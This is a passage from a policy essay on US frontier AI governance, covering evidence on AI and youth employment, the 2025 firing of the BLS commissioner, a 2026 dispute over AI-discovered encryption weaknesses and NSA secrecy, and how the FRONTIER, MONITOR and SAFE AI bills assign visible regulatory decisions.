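The evidence that AI has already reduced employment is less clear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale University compared changes in the mix of American occupations since the release of ChatGPT with earlier periods of technological change, and found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings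 could be right, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring by technology companies may also explain some of the fall among young workers.

For now, many people affected can't tell that AI is responsible. An applicant who never gets an interview does not know whether the employer bought software, hired someone else or cut its budget. That probably limits public attention to the issue. If a regulator published an estimate of how many jobs a new model would eliminate, the loss would be easy to see and politicians would have a number to argue about.

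On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its figures for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are normal because some employers return their survey forms late, but these were unusually large. Hours after the report, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged.

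The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer 86 to 8 in January 2024 for a four-year term, but the law that sets the term lets the president end it early. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

The bureau had not imposed a burden on anyone, but its figures embarrassed the president on a subject that drew public attention. It survived with its powers intact, and staff went on producing the monthly figures, but every later commissioner knows that a bad number can get them dismissed. An AI body that measured job losses would run the same risk even if it never blocked a model. If it also had power over model releases, every bad employment report would bring demands that it use that power.

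### Encryption research and the limits of secrecy

Secrecy has a stronger justification in national security, where publishing a danger can help an attacker. A dispute in December 2026 over AI and encryption shows how far it can go. Encryption scrambles online payments and private messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. It relies on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve, and AI models had become good at mathematics. The dispute became public in stages:

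- **Summer 2026:** The AI companies and the Trump administration began private talks. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were advancing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.
- **2 December:** The NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had "disclosed discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use.
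- **3 December:** *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause this research, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).
- **5 December:** Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models.
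- **8 December:** The NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

Officials probably made some request of this kind. The joint statement does not mention a pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies would have had little reason to include that if nobody had suggested slowing down. It is unclear exactly what officials asked for and which companies agreed.

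The discoveries stayed secret for several months, and some details still are. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The delay also gave the companies time to plan their own move to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics that these weaknesses do not affect. They now expect to finish in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

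But the government could not keep the problem secret and also get it fixed. Banks, hospitals and software companies all have to replace vulnerable encryption, and officials can't urge them to hurry without alerting everyone else. Secrecy also can't stop another laboratory from discovering the same mathematics, as two American companies had done separately. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar difficulty with fallout.

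Partial disclosure also caused confusion. The three-agency statement on 2 December found no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with a form of cryptography, rose that day from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The companies had not said whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin.

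None of this has obviously harmed the NSA. VandeHei thinks it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff for this work, and calls the government's handling "smart, proactive thinking". That may be fair for this episode, in which the companies and the government agreed on the main danger, but it is harder to say the same about the models that officials have reportedly rejected in private. If the public doesn't know which models those were, it can't tell whether officials stopped a real threat or favoured one company over another.

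### Which decisions can stay quiet

The many kinds of decision in frontier AI policy differ greatly in how much attention they attract. The table sorts the main ones by likely visibility and by who would bear the burden. The ratings are judgements based on the cases and polls above.

| Decision | Likely visibility | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Developing test methods | Very low | Almost nobody |
| Setting standards for auditors | Low, though companies follow it closely | Developers and audit firms |
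| Requiring reports of incidents | Low until a serious incident | Developers |
| Setting the pass mark for a dangerous ability | Low at first, high after a refusal | Developers whose models fail; the public if it is too lenient |
| Delaying an unreleased model | Low unless someone leaks it | One developer |
| Restricting a line of research | Low while the secret lasts | Developers; people who could have used an earlier warning |
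| Withdrawing a model already in use | High | One developer and all its customers |
| Limiting how fast capabilities may grow | High | Every frontier developer and its investors |
| Weighing a model's effect on jobs | Very high | Workers if the model is released, employers if it is not |

Much of the remaining work is in the first few rows. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal rules, notes that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. Few voters will ever want to read about the work of inventing those methods.

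The pass mark is the awkward case because it looks like a technical detail but determines which models the government will later refuse. Setting it means deciding how likely a model must be to help someone build a biological weapon before the government keeps it off the market. Better tests can measure that likelihood, but they can't determine how much risk the country should accept in return for the model's benefits. NICE's cost threshold for medicines involves a comparable choice.

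### A quiet technical body

One response is to give a narrow technical body only the decisions in the upper part of the table and leave the rest to elected politicians. The body would write tests, run them and report what a model can do. A minister or cabinet secretary would decide whether to block the model and answer for the result. Britain's arrangement for drugs worked roughly like this whenever ministers paid for a medicine the experts had rejected.

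The main danger, as usual with quiet politics, is that only the industry would be watching. AI companies already take part in drafting legislation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers until *Politico* published a leaked copy in October. Hashim considers it much weaker than the main bill then before the House, and thinks it arguably makes blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Safety campaigners widely criticised the draft, but only after the leak, and a small change to a testing manual might never be leaked or draw criticism.

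A duty to publish results would help, because rival companies, academics and campaigners could then check them. It would not help much with classified tests, and CAISI's experience suggests that senior officials may take control of the results as soon as they matter. Even so, this arrangement keeps technical staff away from the decisions most likely to draw political attacks.

### Private certifiers and open politics

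Another view is that disputes over AI involve trade-offs between safety, growth and freedom that no expert agency can settle neutrally. On this view, politicians should argue about the aims in public and leave the detail to bodies outside government. Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI for part of 2025, proposed a system of this kind in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private organisations that certify AI developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model.

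The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* favours licensed private verifiers over a larger CAISI because the science of safety testing must develop quickly. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. The government is already moving towards private verification. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force on super intelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

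Private certifiers have one advantage for survival, because a president cannot simply dismiss them and members of Congress can't get publicity by cutting their budgets. But a developer that can choose its certifier will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Governments can reduce this risk by assigning certifiers to companies or by checking their work, but then officials have to make contentious decisions again. A voluntary system also lets the most reckless developer stay out.

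After a disaster, voters would probably blame the government anyway, because it had authorised the certifiers. Private governance may make everyday decisions less visible but still leave politicians with the decision they most want to avoid.

### Rules with visible authors

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* seeks legitimacy through visible authorship, which is nearly the opposite of obscurity. The idea is that people are more likely to accept a burdensome rule if they can see who made it and know how to challenge or change it. Rules made quietly can last while the public isn't paying attention, but an agency that has relied on going unnoticed has few defenders once people notice. The Atomic Energy Commission learned this when the public found out that it had withheld its cooling tests.

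Base closures are somewhat encouraging, because they went ahead even though everyone affected knew who had chosen the bases. Public support for AI rules is also broad enough that an elected official might gain from publicly backing one.

Visibility gives opponents a target, though. Everyone knew who had created Medicare's payment board, but that didn't make it more legitimate to Republicans. Commissioner McEntarfer was easy to blame for the jobs figures because she was the public head of the agency that produced them. People also can't judge a rule fairly if they know who made it but not the evidence behind it, as when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without publishing its reasons.

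This approach therefore seems better suited to elected politicians than to technical staff. A politician who blocks a model can defend the choice in an election, but an evaluator who signs an unwelcome finding could lose their job and have little recourse.

### Where three bills put the visible decision

Members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues, but they differ in who would make the visible decisions.

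The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version on 23 July (*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*). It would have given rule-making power to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). The commerce secretary could also have ordered a company to suspend or restrict a model, even one the company used only internally. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

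Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had argued for "truly independent monitors within the AI companies", who would assess and report risks.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders.

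| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators |
| When the visible decision comes | When the government blocks a model | At every release of an advanced model | When the commerce secretary blocks a model or CAISI limits the pace of development |
| Insulation from politicians | Little for the regulator, more for the private testers | Little for the regulator, more for the private testers | Little for either the testers or the regulator |
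| Main risk from industry | Verifiers that depend on the companies they check | The same, with more at stake in each verdict | Evaluators who come to see things as their hosts do |
| Sponsors | A Democrat | A Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

No bill offers the insulation the Federal Reserve has. A regulator inside the Commerce Department sits under a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at will, and after the Slaughter ruling, members of an independent commission would hardly be safer from dismissal. The drafters have had to look for other protections. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of FRONTIER required Congress's auditor to report every year on whether the audit industry remained independent of the companies it checked.

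State law offers another kind of protection. None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, although the original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on several subjects. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling". If a later president filled the federal regulator with loyalists, a state could still enforce its own rules. State enforcement does not protect the federal agency itself, but it makes capturing or closing the agency less useful to a company that wants no rules.

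Under MONITOR, the regulator would make publicly visible decisions most often. Regular approvals might become as dull as most drug approvals, and developers would know in advance what they needed. Each refusal or late decision would still be news, because customers and investors would be waiting for the model. FRONTIER's regulator would attract less attention until an emergency, when it would have to act against a company without a binding federal standard to cite.

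SAFE AI gives the power to block a release to the commerce secretary, a political appointee who can defend the decision in public. That makes sense if technical staff need protection, but the timing makes less sense because the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. During that period, the government could block a model without yet having the evaluators and standards needed to justify the decision, much as it did in June 2026.

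The draft bill would also let CAISI require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep to them. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a limit would cost every leading developer money and might affect jobs across the economy, so CAISI should expect the public to notice. The bill would leave this decision to CAISI, even though it gives the secretary the much smaller decision of whether to stop a single model.
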